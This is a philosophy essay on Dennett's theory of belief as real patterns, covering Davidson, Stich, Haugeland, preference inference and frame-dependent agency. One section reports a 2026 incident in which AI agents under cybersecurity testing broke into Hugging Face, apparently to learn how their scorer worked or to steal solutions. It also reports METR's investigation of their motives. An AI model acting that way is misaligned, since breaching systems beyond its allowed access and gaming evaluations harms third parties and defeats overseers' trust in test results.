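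Dennett replied that a centre of gravity is an abstract object, a mathematical point defined in terms of physical forces. He then defined another point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. The two have the same status as abstract objects, but physicists can use centres of gravity to describe real forces, while nobody has any use for the centre of the lost socks. If we call the first real and the second bogus, it is because of this difference, and Dennett wanted to call beliefs real for the same kind of reason.

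In 1993 Dennett used the analogy to answer Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who had argued that if creatures do not strictly speaking have beliefs, then beliefs cannot help them to survive. He replied that the same reasoning would mean a low centre of gravity cannot help to keep a sailing boat from capsizing, because the boat does not strictly speaking have one.

Some readers of a draft of the 1991 article had also concluded that beliefs, on Dennett's view, do not cause anything. Dennett denied this in a note. He wrote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he described has thereby found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a further difference one can test by varying the conditions. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will produce the belief that lunch is free more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and its power to draw a crowd will differ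 in the same way. Changing the sign's colour or lettering will affect the crowd less than changing what it means to the people who read it.

This argument depends on varying the conditions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Changing the sign's meaning, however, does change the crowd. A critic might still object that the neurons of the passers-by do all the causing. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejects one assumption behind this objection, that a mental state's causal powers must depend on small-scale structure inside the person, and complains that even Dennett conceded too much to those who raise it.

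### Five views of one pattern

Dennett used the idea of a pattern to compare five positions on belief: his own, Fodor's, Davidson's, Churchland's and Richard Rorty's. Rorty, an American philosopher, rejected the idea that our theories succeed because they correspond to reality.

| Philosopher | Dennett's label in 1991 | View of the pattern that folk psychology describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Industrial-strength realism | It is real only if it matches a pattern of structures in the brain |
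| Davidson | Regular-strength realism | It is real, and rival interpretations measure it as different scales measure temperature |
| Dennett | Mild realism | It is real, but rival interpretations may pick out patterns that conflict |
| Rorty | Milder-than-mild irrealism | It is only in the eyes of the beholders |
| Churchland | Eliminative materialism | It is useful but noisy, neuroscientists will find a better one, and there are no beliefs |

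Dennett argued, against Rorty, that the success of folk psychology needs an explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart correctly shows the coastline and the hazards. Similarly, we deal better with other people by using folk psychology than by using astrology. Dennett supposed that Rorty might call this success an illusion that people who practise folk psychology encourage in one another. He replied that astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns and a loyal following, but people have only ever got rich by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

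The comparison makes the reality of beliefs depend on evidence. In 1981 Dennett imagined that astrology successfully predicted the behaviour of some people, though no such people are known. He suggested that if there were, we could call them astrological systems and would want to know why the method worked on them.

Rorty may not have held the view that this argument attacks. In 1993 Dennett conceded that "irrealism" had been an unfair label, and that calling his own position "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake. He still disagreed with Rorty's proposal to drop the distinction between real objects and objects of thought. His example was Belgium's gold, much of which was in Fort Knox. Its role in the world economy depended only on people believing it was there. If someone secretly moved the gold, the belief would still steady the economy, and we would need the distinction to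 describe what had happened.

Churchland posed a different problem, because he admired the predictive power of folk psychology and still expected neuroscience to replace it. Dennett agreed that a description of every neuron would predict much of what folk psychology treats as noise. But that description would be close to a bit map of the brain, and far too cumbersome to use. To replace folk psychology, neuroscientists would have to find a pattern that offered a better balance of accuracy and ease of use, which Dennett thought possible but unlikely. His reply works only if usefulness counts towards the reality of a pattern, as he had argued for centres of gravity, because otherwise Churchland could answer that a false theory may also be easy to use.

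Dennett thought that Fodor and Churchland had both committed themselves to more than the evidence supported, Fodor to matching structures in the brain and Churchland to a better theory that nobody yet had. He did not claim to have refuted either of them. The simpler cases show that a pattern can be real and useful without such structures or such a theory, and he concluded that the same is quite possibly true of beliefs.

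## Can two conflicting interpretations both be right?

Near the end of Dennett's 1991 article, Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on dot patterns, bet on what a woman named Ella will do. Each attributes a set of beliefs, desires and intentions to her. Brown might hold that she thinks a chess player should bring the queen out early, or that she wants to talk about football on Mondays. The two sets agree in outline but differ in some details, because the men have simplified her differently. Both predict her well, and both expect to lose a certain share of their bets.

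On one point they differ dramatically. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

### Why Ella's death might not settle it

Dennett considered how the two men would fare over a long series of bets. Often they agree and are right. Sometimes they agree and are wrong, and both put the loss down to noise. When they disagree, either man may win, or neither. The wins might balance out over the years, with no regularity that would help either man improve his scheme, even though any single win would look like strong evidence for the winner's theory. In that case, Dennett argued, there may be no ground for saying that one account is closer to the truth.

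Dennett held that even if Ella kills herself, and Brown wins the bet that matters most, this would not necessarily show that Brown had interpreted her better. Jones can call his failure noise, which is no less principled than Brown doing the same when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

It seems that a closer look at her last moments would have to favour Brown. Dennett agreed that it would, and that with enough detail someone might have foreseen the outcome much earlier. But examining such detail means giving up the intentional stance for the design stance or the physical stance. Both men had chosen to ignore that detail so that they could make predictions in practice. They knew that whenever they were about to be wrong, there would probably be signs they were not looking for. Even a brain scan that predicted the movement of her finger would not by itself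 show whose account of her beliefs and desires had been right all along.

Dennett concluded that two systems of belief attribution could differ substantially, even in their predictions, while "no deeper fact of the matter" made one of them the description of Ella's real beliefs. The choice between them would be up to the observer. This depends on Fodor being wrong, because if Ella's beliefs were sentences in her brain, one could in principle read them and see which man was right. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds that Dennett and Davidson both rely instead on the bold conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and wants and the truth about it. If so, when two best judgements conflict, no further fact makes one of them correct.

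Dennett thought that some interpretations fail. Suppose Jones refused to admit that he had lost the bet. He might say that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent a reason for that fantasy. Dennett considered an interpretation refuted if defending it required one strange belief after another, each with its own explanation. Such an interpretation also fails the compression test, since a scheme that needs a new clause for every awkward fact soon becomes as long as a list of the facts. Jones would do better to admit an error, which adds only one exception to his scheme.

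### Fahrenheit and Celsius

The idea that there may be no way to decide between rival interpretations comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who taught Davidson. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour as evidence. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts" and, with suitable adjustments elsewhere, make either translation fit everything the speakers would say. Quine concluded that no translation is uniquely correct. Davidson met the same difficulty when he asked how one could construct a whole theory of what a speaker means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the resulting thesis: there will always be rival interpretations and no objective criterion to decide between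 them.

Davidson did not find this alarming. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. There is a rule for converting one scale into the other:

F = 1.8 C + 32

Any temperature can be given in either Fahrenheit or Celsius, so people who use different scales need not disagree about the weather. Davidson thought that one person's sentences can similarly capture another person's thoughts in more than one way, and that this doesn't make the thoughts any less real.

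Dennett called Davidson's thermometer analogy flawed. Two people with different thermometers will make the same bet on whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones make different bets on whether Ella will live, and no conversion rule turns "she will kill herself" into "she will not". He thought Davidson had overlooked that the same data could contain two conflicting patterns, and that the people who found them would disagree about which parts were pattern and which were noise.

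A defender of Davidson could answer that Davidson's rival interpretations all fit the evidence equally well, whereas Brown's and Jones's each get something wrong that the other gets right. Dennett would say that no interpretation fits everything, because treating a person as a rational agent always simplifies. He saw no serious reason Davidson couldn't agree with him, as long as Davidson then admitted that indeterminacy is not trivial.

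The French philosopher Pascal Engel objects in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995) that this leaves the patterns too weak and indeterminate to support the realism Dennett wanted, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how they relate to anything physical. Engel considers Davidson's notion of a pattern more realistic, though still not realistic enough. Ella's case supports at least part of his complaint, because if both men have found real patterns, the reality of a pattern does not settle whether she intended to die.

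### Could the tie last?

Dennett's reply to Davidson works only if two schemes can keep making different predictions and still be equally successful. We can calculate how long that could last. In the simple case where every bet is on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of Brown and Jones wins whenever they disagree.

Suppose Brown's scheme is slightly better and wins 55 percent of the disagreements. After 100 disagreements he will be ahead by about 10 wins, but that could easily be luck, since two equally good bettors typically end up about 10 wins apart. After 1,000 disagreements his expected lead is 100, while the typical gap from luck alone is about 32. After 10,000 his expected lead is 1,000, and the typical gap from luck is 100. Any constant difference in accuracy will show eventually. The two schemes could stay tied forever only if they were exactly equally accurate, which would be a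 remarkable coincidence.

A difference in simplicity can't preserve the tie either. If Jones's scheme is shorter to state, it saves a fixed number of bits, but correcting its extra errors keeps adding bits for as long as the betting continues.

Dennett claimed only that a stable tie is possible. A human life is too short for anyone to see 10,000 disagreements about Ella, and there may be only one about suicide. But a tie that lasts only because there is no more behaviour to observe is weak evidence that there is no fact about which interpretation is right. There may also be facts about what she would have done in situations that never arose, and these could favour Brown or Jones. Dennett can't easily dismiss such facts, because his argument about the Martians and the stockbroker relied on facts of the same kind.

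Even when two schemes tie exactly, combining them can produce a better one. Suppose that in every 100 bets the two men agree on 90, of which they win 81, and that they split the other ten evenly. Each man is then wrong 14 times in 100, and it takes about 58 bits to record where his scheme fails. Someone who knows both schemes can expect an error rate of 10 percent where they agree and 50 percent where they don't. She needs about 42 bits for the agreed cases and 10 for the disputed ones, or 52 in all. Over enough bets, the 6 bits she saves per hundred will add up to more than the bits needed to state a second scheme.

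She can only give even odds on Ella's suicide. One might take her success to mean that Ella's state of mind was indefinite on the disputed points, not that Ella had two conflicting sets of attitudes, both equally real. Dennett could answer that 58 bits is still well below the 100 of the bit map, so both of the simpler patterns pass his test. He could add that the combined scheme doesn't describe a rational agent at all, since it ascribes no single set of beliefs and desires. That answer is fair, but it makes the choice less arbitrary than he suggested. When two schemes tie, their disagreements help show where neither deserves much trust.

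### One record of behaviour, opposite goals

In a note, Dennett mentioned another kind of case, in which two people predict exactly the same behavior from a machine but think it is running different programs. They therefore disagree about which of its actions are errors. More data cannot settle the disagreement, because their predictions never differ. Dennett held that the question of which program the machine is really running has no answer.

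Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about goals. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Because people make systematic mistakes, the program has to infer their goals and their way of making mistakes together.

The proof divides an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, gives each possible action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A planner and a reward function together fit the agent if

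p(R) = π

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner (a procedure that maps reward functions to behaviour) that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out these odd interpretations.

For example, suppose a restaurant offers Ella two dishes each evening, and she always orders as the table shows. On the first reading, steak is worth 1 to her, lobster 0 and soup −1, and she picks the dish with the higher value. On the reversed reading, steak is worth −1, lobster 0 and soup 1, and she picks the dish with the lower value.

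| Menu | She orders | Values if she is rational | Values if she is anti-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak or lobster | Steak | 1 against 0 | −1 against 0 |
| Lobster or soup | Lobster | 0 against −1 | 0 against 1 |
| Steak or soup | Steak | 1 against −1 | −1 against 1 |

Ella's three orders fit both a rational woman who loves steak and an anti-rational one who hates it. A longer menu won't help us choose between these readings, because both will predict the same order from it. Asking her won't help either. If she says she loves steak, a rational Ella is telling the truth because she wants to be understood, while an anti-rational Ella wants to mislead us and is failing at that too.

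This works for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits whenever the original does. It is also about equally simple, because adding two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a small constant. This assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could rig a language to favour a chosen pair.

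Other strange pairs are also among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does. In another, it wants, at each moment, exactly what it is doing, so it never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we would consider sensible is more complicated than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with such cases but offer it as a conjecture, not a proof. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

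The result concerns an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so, unlike the tie between Brown and Jones, it doesn't depend on a shortage of data. The two readings of Ella's dinners are more like Fahrenheit and Celsius, because an exact rule converts one into the other. But a friend who wanted to please her would order steak on one reading and soup on the other. Unlike Davidson's temperature scales, then, two interpretations can agree on every prediction and still conflict about what would be good for someone.

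### Answers to the result

An interpretationist can reply that the anti-rational interpretation of Ella was never a candidate. Dennett's procedure is to assume rationality until behaviour forces a revision, so an interpreter who follows it will always conclude that Ella loves steak. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a "normative assumption", a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. They think we must all share some such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong. Their result shows that compression alone cannot tell us what an agent's goals are, because the observer must also assume rationality. It doesn't refute the intentional stance, which already includes that assumption.

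The assumption of rationality also has to be the right strength. If we treat people as perfectly rational, we must conclude that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not want to reach it. Many methods instead assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but make random slips. These methods go wrong when someone keeps repeating the same mistake, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent.

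Another answer is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and a starting state. One could instead propose "laws" that produce the same history from any starting state, and by similar reasoning these would be nearly as simple as the real ones. If we can still use simplicity to find the right laws, perhaps we can use it to find the right goals. One difference is that physicists can test the same laws from many starting conditions, whereas nobody can give Ella new goals and watch the same planner pursue them.

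An engineer might be able to do this with a computer program by changing its goal. If the behaviour changes too, she has refuted the reading on which the program would act the same way whatever it wanted. But she has not refuted the reversed reading. One observer can say that she replaced R with a new goal R′, another can say that she replaced −R with −R′, and the two readings will again predict the same behaviour. To rule out the reversed reading, she would need an independent reason to say that what she stored in the program represents winning rather than losing.

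Knowing the whole mechanism may leave the same gap. A reader asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a rule for inferring the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Armstrong replied only that a post on the issue was coming.

### What did OpenAI's agents want?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators had to choose between two accounts of the agents' goal. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the purpose as stealing solutions to the tasks. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’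 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

The break-in fits both accounts, since an agent that wanted a passing score could have used either kind of information. But what the agents already knew and believed favours METR's account. They had found a way to produce the answers the test required, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They also believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for cheating. An agent with these beliefs has little use for another copy of the answer but good reason to find out what the scorer checks. The goal we infer depends on the beliefs we ascribe, as it did with the chess player who gives away her queen.

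The investigators also used AI systems to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. In a summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason and lists finding solutions among the others. Even if the percentages are right, the agents differed in their main motives, and stealing solutions may have been the main aim of a large minority.

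METR warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want other agents' records to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help and just hoped to find something useful. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and had noticed that the AI system doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

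Changing what the agents believed would have been a more direct test. If someone had told them that the scorer looked only at the answer, those that wanted to get past its checks should have lost interest in the scorer, while those that wanted worked solutions might have carried on. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigation did not cover how training had given the agents these motives.

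## Is this instrumentalism under another name?

An instrumentalist and a follower of Dennett would both say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. They disagree only about whether that claim is true. Dennett thought it was, because it describes a real pattern. Many critics have replied that, given his reasons for calling the pattern real, his view is still instrumentalism.

### The collapse argument

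One can assemble the charge from things Dennett himself wrote:

1. A pattern is worth calling real because a predictor can use it.
2. How useful a pattern is depends on the predictor's powers and interests.
3. A system is an agent if the pattern that the intentional stance picks out in its behaviour is worth calling real.
4. Therefore, whether a system is an agent depends on who is asking.

To conclude that Dennett is an instrumentalist, a critic must also assume that if something depends on who is asking, it is not a fact about the system.

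Premise 1 echoes Dennett's view that centres of gravity are real because physicists have a use for them. Premise 2 fits his example of Martians who can predict a stockbroker's behaviour without the intentional stance, which we cannot do. Premise 3 is close to his 1981 definition of a believer as a system whose behaviour can be predicted well from the intentional stance.

Dennett can resist premise 1 by pointing to his compression test, which does not mention use. He wrote that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns in the dots that we miss, and that these patterns "would be there all along". His example of the centre of population of the United States separates existence from use more clearly. He defined it as the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. He doubted that any science needed this point, but he was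 quite sure that it lay further west than ten years before. Its location does not depend on its usefulness, though its usefulness may affect whether anybody talks about it.

Compression alone, however, can't explain why beliefs deserve more attention than other patterns, because it admits so many of them (McAllister even argues that every pattern is real). Dennett therefore uses compression to decide whether a pattern exists and usefulness to decide whether it is worth our attention. The collapse argument is about the usefulness test, and it threatens the compression test only if the two are the same.

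### Useful fictions and ideal reasoners

The charge of instrumentalism is older than Dennett's article on patterns. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), the American philosopher Stephen Stich called Dennett a self-professed instrumentalist, and he had good evidence. Dennett had described beliefs as "idealized fictions" that help us calculate what people will do. He had also borrowed Hans Reichenbach's distinction between illata, which are things a theory says exist, such as electrons, and abstracta, which are products of calculation. He counted beliefs as abstracta. Stich complained that Dennett's position kept shifting, because the same paper also placed the ordinary notion of belief somewhere between illata and abstracta.

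Dennett had a moral reason for saying so little about what beliefs are made of. Suppose two people can both believe that snow is white only if their brains share some physical state or run the same program. Research might then show that people share no such thing, which would mean that nobody has beliefs. Dennett thought that without beliefs there could be no responsible action. If having beliefs only means being predictable from the intentional stance, almost no discovery about the brain could show that nobody has them.

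Stich replied with one of Dennett's own examples. Dennett had conceded that we might be startled to learn that some "people" were organic puppets, remotely controlled by Martians, and that this would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so on Dennett's theory the discovery should change nothing. Stich took this to show that the concept of belief we use in moral judgements is not an instrumentalist one, though he admitted he was relying more on a hunch than an argument. Dennett could answer that the intentional stance works better on the Martians than on the puppets. To predict what a puppet will do when its radio link fails or its controller changes plans, we have to consider what the Martian believes and wants.

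Stich also attacked the assumption of rationality. He thought Dennett was wrong to say that we question other people's rationality only as a last resort. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he values a quarter at 23 cents or means to cheat him.

Stich used two examples of safety workers to show what standard we apply when we interpret other people. Oscar, an engineer, had data that logically entailed an equation any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have derived it until a mathematician proved a new theorem, six months after the factory exploded. An ideal reasoner would have believed the equation at once, but we excuse Oscar for missing it. Otto had memorised the rule that a flashing red light means evacuation. He saw the light, but he says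 it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We do not excuse Otto, and start to look for a hidden motive. Stich concluded that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal reasoner, so only strange mistakes make us doubt our interpretation.

Stich considered two ways for Dennett to respond. One is to keep the ideal reasoner as the standard and play down the exceptions. Dennett sometimes suggested that evolution would keep exceptions rare, but natural selection rewards useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. The other is to study imperfect versions of the ideal reasoner and find which one best fits a given person or species. Stich preferred this, but Dennett had worried that any permitted level of error would be arbitrary, like a rule that a game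 of chess is legal if it has at most *k* illegal moves.

Dennett's later compression test offers a way to set the level without choosing *k*. Adding "he makes mistakes in subtraction" to a description of the boy takes a few bits, and it is worth adding if it saves more bits than that in the list of failed predictions. The test does not remove Stich's deeper doubt, which was that we often have no idea what a system ought to believe. When a fly passes, should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food there? If we can't answer this with any theory of rationality, the observer has to choose, and the beliefs she finds will depend partly on her choice.

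Stich's own theory also depends partly on the observer. He was a realist in holding that a belief is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. But he thought we identify *which* belief it is by its similarity to the state that would lead us to assert the sentence we use to report it. How similar the two must be varies with the purpose of the conversation, and we cannot identify the beliefs of very alien minds this way. So one can reject instrumentalism and still think that the observer helps determine what a system believes.

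### Can belief be objective if only an interpreter can see it?

According to Lynne Rudder Baker's *Instrumental Intentionality* (1989), many physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, think that either beliefs and desires are scientifically respectable or every sentence that ascribes them is false. Dennett seemed to offer a third option, on which such sentences are legitimate tools. Baker argued that this option fails because his official theory conflicts with how he treats its key concepts. She acknowledged that he was still developing his position and might no longer hold everything she attributed to him. His article "Real Patterns" appeared two years later.

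The concept of design shows how such a conflict can arise. Dennett needed it because the intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed, but critics have posed a dilemma about it. If design is objective, so that evolution really did give frogs their eyes for finding food, then it should be just as true that frogs want food, and Dennett is a realist about goals with no need for the word "mild". If design instead depends on interpretation, as an old flat iron becomes a doorstop because somebody uses it as one, then goals depend on interpretation too. But by the same reasoning so does much of science, because scientists also choose which causes to pick out and how to describe them.

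Dennett relied on objective design when he appealed to natural selection for a starting point in ascribing desires, but he stressed interpretation when he discussed machines. He could accept the second half of the dilemma with less damage to his position than it seems. Maraguat and Wallace both gave the patterns that physicists describe the same status as those of psychology, and neither concluded that physics describes nothing real. The dilemma is damaging only if nothing that depends on a choice of description is objective. A critic needs nearly the same assumption to infer instrumentalism from the collapse argument.

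Engel objected to premise 1, which links reality to use. He argued that if Dennett calls beliefs useful abstracta and the centre of the lost socks a useless one, he must also explain what the usefulness consists in. If it is only success in prediction, an instrumentalist can agree. If it is a fit with something independent of us, Dennett is a realist and should say what beliefs fit. Engel also asked how belief could be objective if it is discernible only from the intentional stance. The two claims are compatible, just as a message in cipher exists before anyone reads it, even though only someone who tries the right key can read it.

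Engel's harder question was how the pattern an interpreter sees relates to the underlying physical processes. Dennett liked to speak of transduction, the conversion of one kind of signal into another. A telephone converts electric current into sound, but it does so according to a law. If laws also connect brain states with beliefs, Dennett ends up close to Fodor or Churchland, whose views he rejected. If there are no such laws, the two patterns seem to match by coincidence, as though God were coordinating them.

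The chess player in the Game of Life suggests a way between these options. Conway's rule and the starting arrangement fix every later position on the chessboard, without any extra law about cells and queens. The correspondence between the cells and the chess game is also not a coincidence, because somebody would have had to arrange the cells to compute chess moves. Many other arrangements would have produced the same game, which is why no simple law links a particular set of cells to a threatened queen. Engel insisted that the connection be intelligible and not a brute fact, and in this case it is intelligible. For people, the explanation would have to come from evolution and learning, and nobody can yet give it in full.

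### Recognition that can go wrong

In "Pattern and Being" (1993), John Haugeland raised an objection to Dennett. As Engel reports it, Haugeland asked whether the features of a pattern belong to the thing itself or to our recognition of it. A flock of birds may look like a V, but if it forms a V only in the sense that we see it as one, the pattern depends on the observer. Engel thought Dennett could answer this, because by a recognisable pattern Dennett meant one that is recognisable in principle, since the data are not random.

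Haugeland thought objectivity also required standards by which someone who claims to recognise a pattern can turn out to be mistaken. In a passage quoted in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, he contrasted recognising something, which can be done wrongly, with merely responding to it, which is neither right nor wrong. A participant in an online reading group on the essay, *Reading for Feburary* (Streetlight, 2016), explains that these standards apply to a whole domain of objects. When something appears to violate them, we have misperceived it or misunderstood the domain.

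Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains how this works in Haugeland's later book, *Having Thought*. Suppose a woman sees an animal in the distance and takes it for a deer, then gets closer and takes it for a cow. These findings conflict only if she also holds that deer do not turn into cows. If she does, and every closer look shows a cow, she has to give up her judgment that it was a deer. Haugeland called the ability to recognise animals a mundane skill, and the ability to notice that certain findings cannot all be correct a constitutive skill. With both skills, even a whole community can discover that it was wrong. This could not happen with greetings, because any gesture that everyone treats as a proper greeting is one.

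In the intentional stance, findings conflict when together they would make the system irrational. An observer may decide that a chess program wants to win and knows where the pieces stand, and then see it give away its queen for nothing. These three findings conflict, so she has to conclude that the program has blundered, that it has set a trap, or that it wants to lose, and its later moves may show which. She can't make her first interpretation correct by preferring it. So if "depends on who is asking" means that each observer's answer is right for that observer, Haugeland's account gives Dennett a good reason to reject it.

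Jackman objects that Haugeland leaves no way for the standards to be wrong. He borrows an example from other philosophers in which all cats turn out to have always been robots. If being an animal is one of the standards for being a cat, we would have to say that there had never been any cats. Jackman thinks we would instead say that cats are machines and that we had been wrong about them. The same problem arises for belief. If rationality is to belief what the rules are to chess, an irrational set of beliefs is as impossible as an illegal move, yet Jackman agrees with Stich that almost everyone's beliefs contain inconsistencies. If nothing could show that the standards were false, the observer's choice would matter again, because she would be choosing the standards.

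Haugeland had part of an answer. Standards rule out most of what we can imagine happening, and if what they rule out keeps happening, we have to give them up. Someone who tried to hold the weather to standards of rationality would soon have to do so. For Haugeland, adopting a stance therefore meant more than choosing a vocabulary. It meant committing oneself to standards and refusing to ignore findings that violate them. The philosopher Quill Kukla has since developed the idea that stances are embodied practices, in which people prepare to deal with things that may resist them. On this view, nobody can step outside every stance to check which of their objects are real. That would undercut instrumentalism, because an instrumentalist needs a position outside all stances from which to call beliefs fictions and neurons facts.

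### Relative to a frame, or up to the observer?

The conclusion of the collapse argument can mean two different things, which an example from physics helps to separate. A passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground:

velocity relative to the ground = velocity relative to the train + 30

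There is no answer to how fast she is moving until we specify a frame of reference. Once we have, the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion or on where the person asking is, because someone on the platform can also calculate her velocity relative to the train. Whether the train is pleasant to travel on, by contrast, may be up to the passenger.

Premise 2, about the predictor's powers and interests, shows only that agency is relative to a frame. Let U(S, P) be how much better a predictor P can predict a system S by taking the intentional stance than by using the best other method available to P. If S is a stockbroker, U is large when P is a human and close to zero when P is one of Nozick's Martians. These values don't conflict, because they are for different predictors. Humans and Martians should agree on both, since the Martian can work out how much humans gain from the stance, and a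 human can see that the Martian gains almost nothing. So U depends on which predictor we specify, not on who calculates it. We can treat the predictor's interests the same way, by specifying what P wants to predict and how serious P's mistakes would be.

Dennett would probably not have been satisfied with this, because "the stockbroker is an agent" still has no truth value until someone names a predictor, and he wanted to avoid that kind of dependence. But some quantities in physics are the same in different frames. The walking passenger moves 1 metre per second faster than a seated one, whether we measure from the train or from the ground. Dennett claims something similar for beliefs in his reply to Nozick. It is true for the Martian too that the stockbroker's order could have been placed in many ways, even if the Martian has no need of that fact. The pattern would then exist for every predictor,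 and only its usefulness would vary.

The comparison is limited because nobody has a rule for converting one predictor's interpretation into another's, as physicists have for velocities in different frames. When two interpretations contradict each other, as Brown's and Jones's do about Ella, identifying the predictor behind each one does not reconcile them.

### Four choices behind a thermostat

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency is relative to a reference frame. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. They list four conditions that a system such as a thermostat must meet to be an agent, and argue that judging whether it meets each one requires first making a choice. They call a set of these four choices a reference frame.

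| Condition for agency | What the frame has to specify | A case where the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | A boundary | A person holding a stick, with the stick counted as part of the person or not |
| It is the source of its own actions | The variables in a causal model | The model contains an agent on one choice of variables and none on another |
| It has a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees |
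| It adapts to what happens to it | Which changes in behaviour count | A program that always gives the same response to the same input |

Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which suggests that agency is up to the observer. Most of their cases support a weaker conclusion. A person and a person with a stick are two different systems, so it is no surprise if their properties differ. They anticipate this objection about boundaries and answer that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone. But adaptation is similar. The program in the last row changes its output when its input changes, and it never changes the rule that connects them. Both statements are true and conflict only if we use "adapts" for both, so the case is more like an ambiguous word than a velocity that differs between reference frames.

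The comparison with velocity fits the choice of causal variables better. That choice can affect whether the same system counts as an agent, but once it is fixed, anyone who applies the method should get the same answer.

Goals cause the most trouble, because an observer can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal. The observer could say that the broken thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill. A frame therefore needs a principle that excludes goals like these. If any principle is allowed, an observer can choose one that makes the rock an agent, and the collapse argument succeeds.

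Abel and colleagues do not defend a particular principle for choosing frames, but they suggest that one could follow Dennett and choose them by their power to predict or explain. That would exclude the rock, because we can predict everything it does from its weight and the slope of the hill. It would also bring back the predictor, whose powers determine how much an explanation helps, but the predictor would just be another thing the frame has to specify. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of reference frames and the proof of their claim for future work. Until somebody does this work, we cannot say whether agency has anything like the conversion rule for velocities, or any quantities that are the same in all reasonable frames.

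### The same disagreement about AI systems

People who write about AI still read Dennett in both ways. The September 2026 overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as free of metaphysical commitment. It concludes that describing a language model in terms of intentions, however natural, is not evidence that the model has any, and that claims that it does need independent support. One of its examples is a classic experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

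The experiment shows how readily people take the intentional stance. Dennett's criterion was how well the stance predicts, and people may eagerly use a method that predicts badly. The experiment therefore gives us good reason to distrust our first impressions of a chatbot, but it does not count against a theory on which having beliefs amounts to being consistently predictable from that stance.

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether there is an observer-independent fact about which systems are agents. Some say there is none, and one adds that the same is true of every other category. Others think agency also depends on what happens inside a system. A metal ball that somebody steers with a hidden magnet may look like it is chasing something, but it is not an agent on its own.

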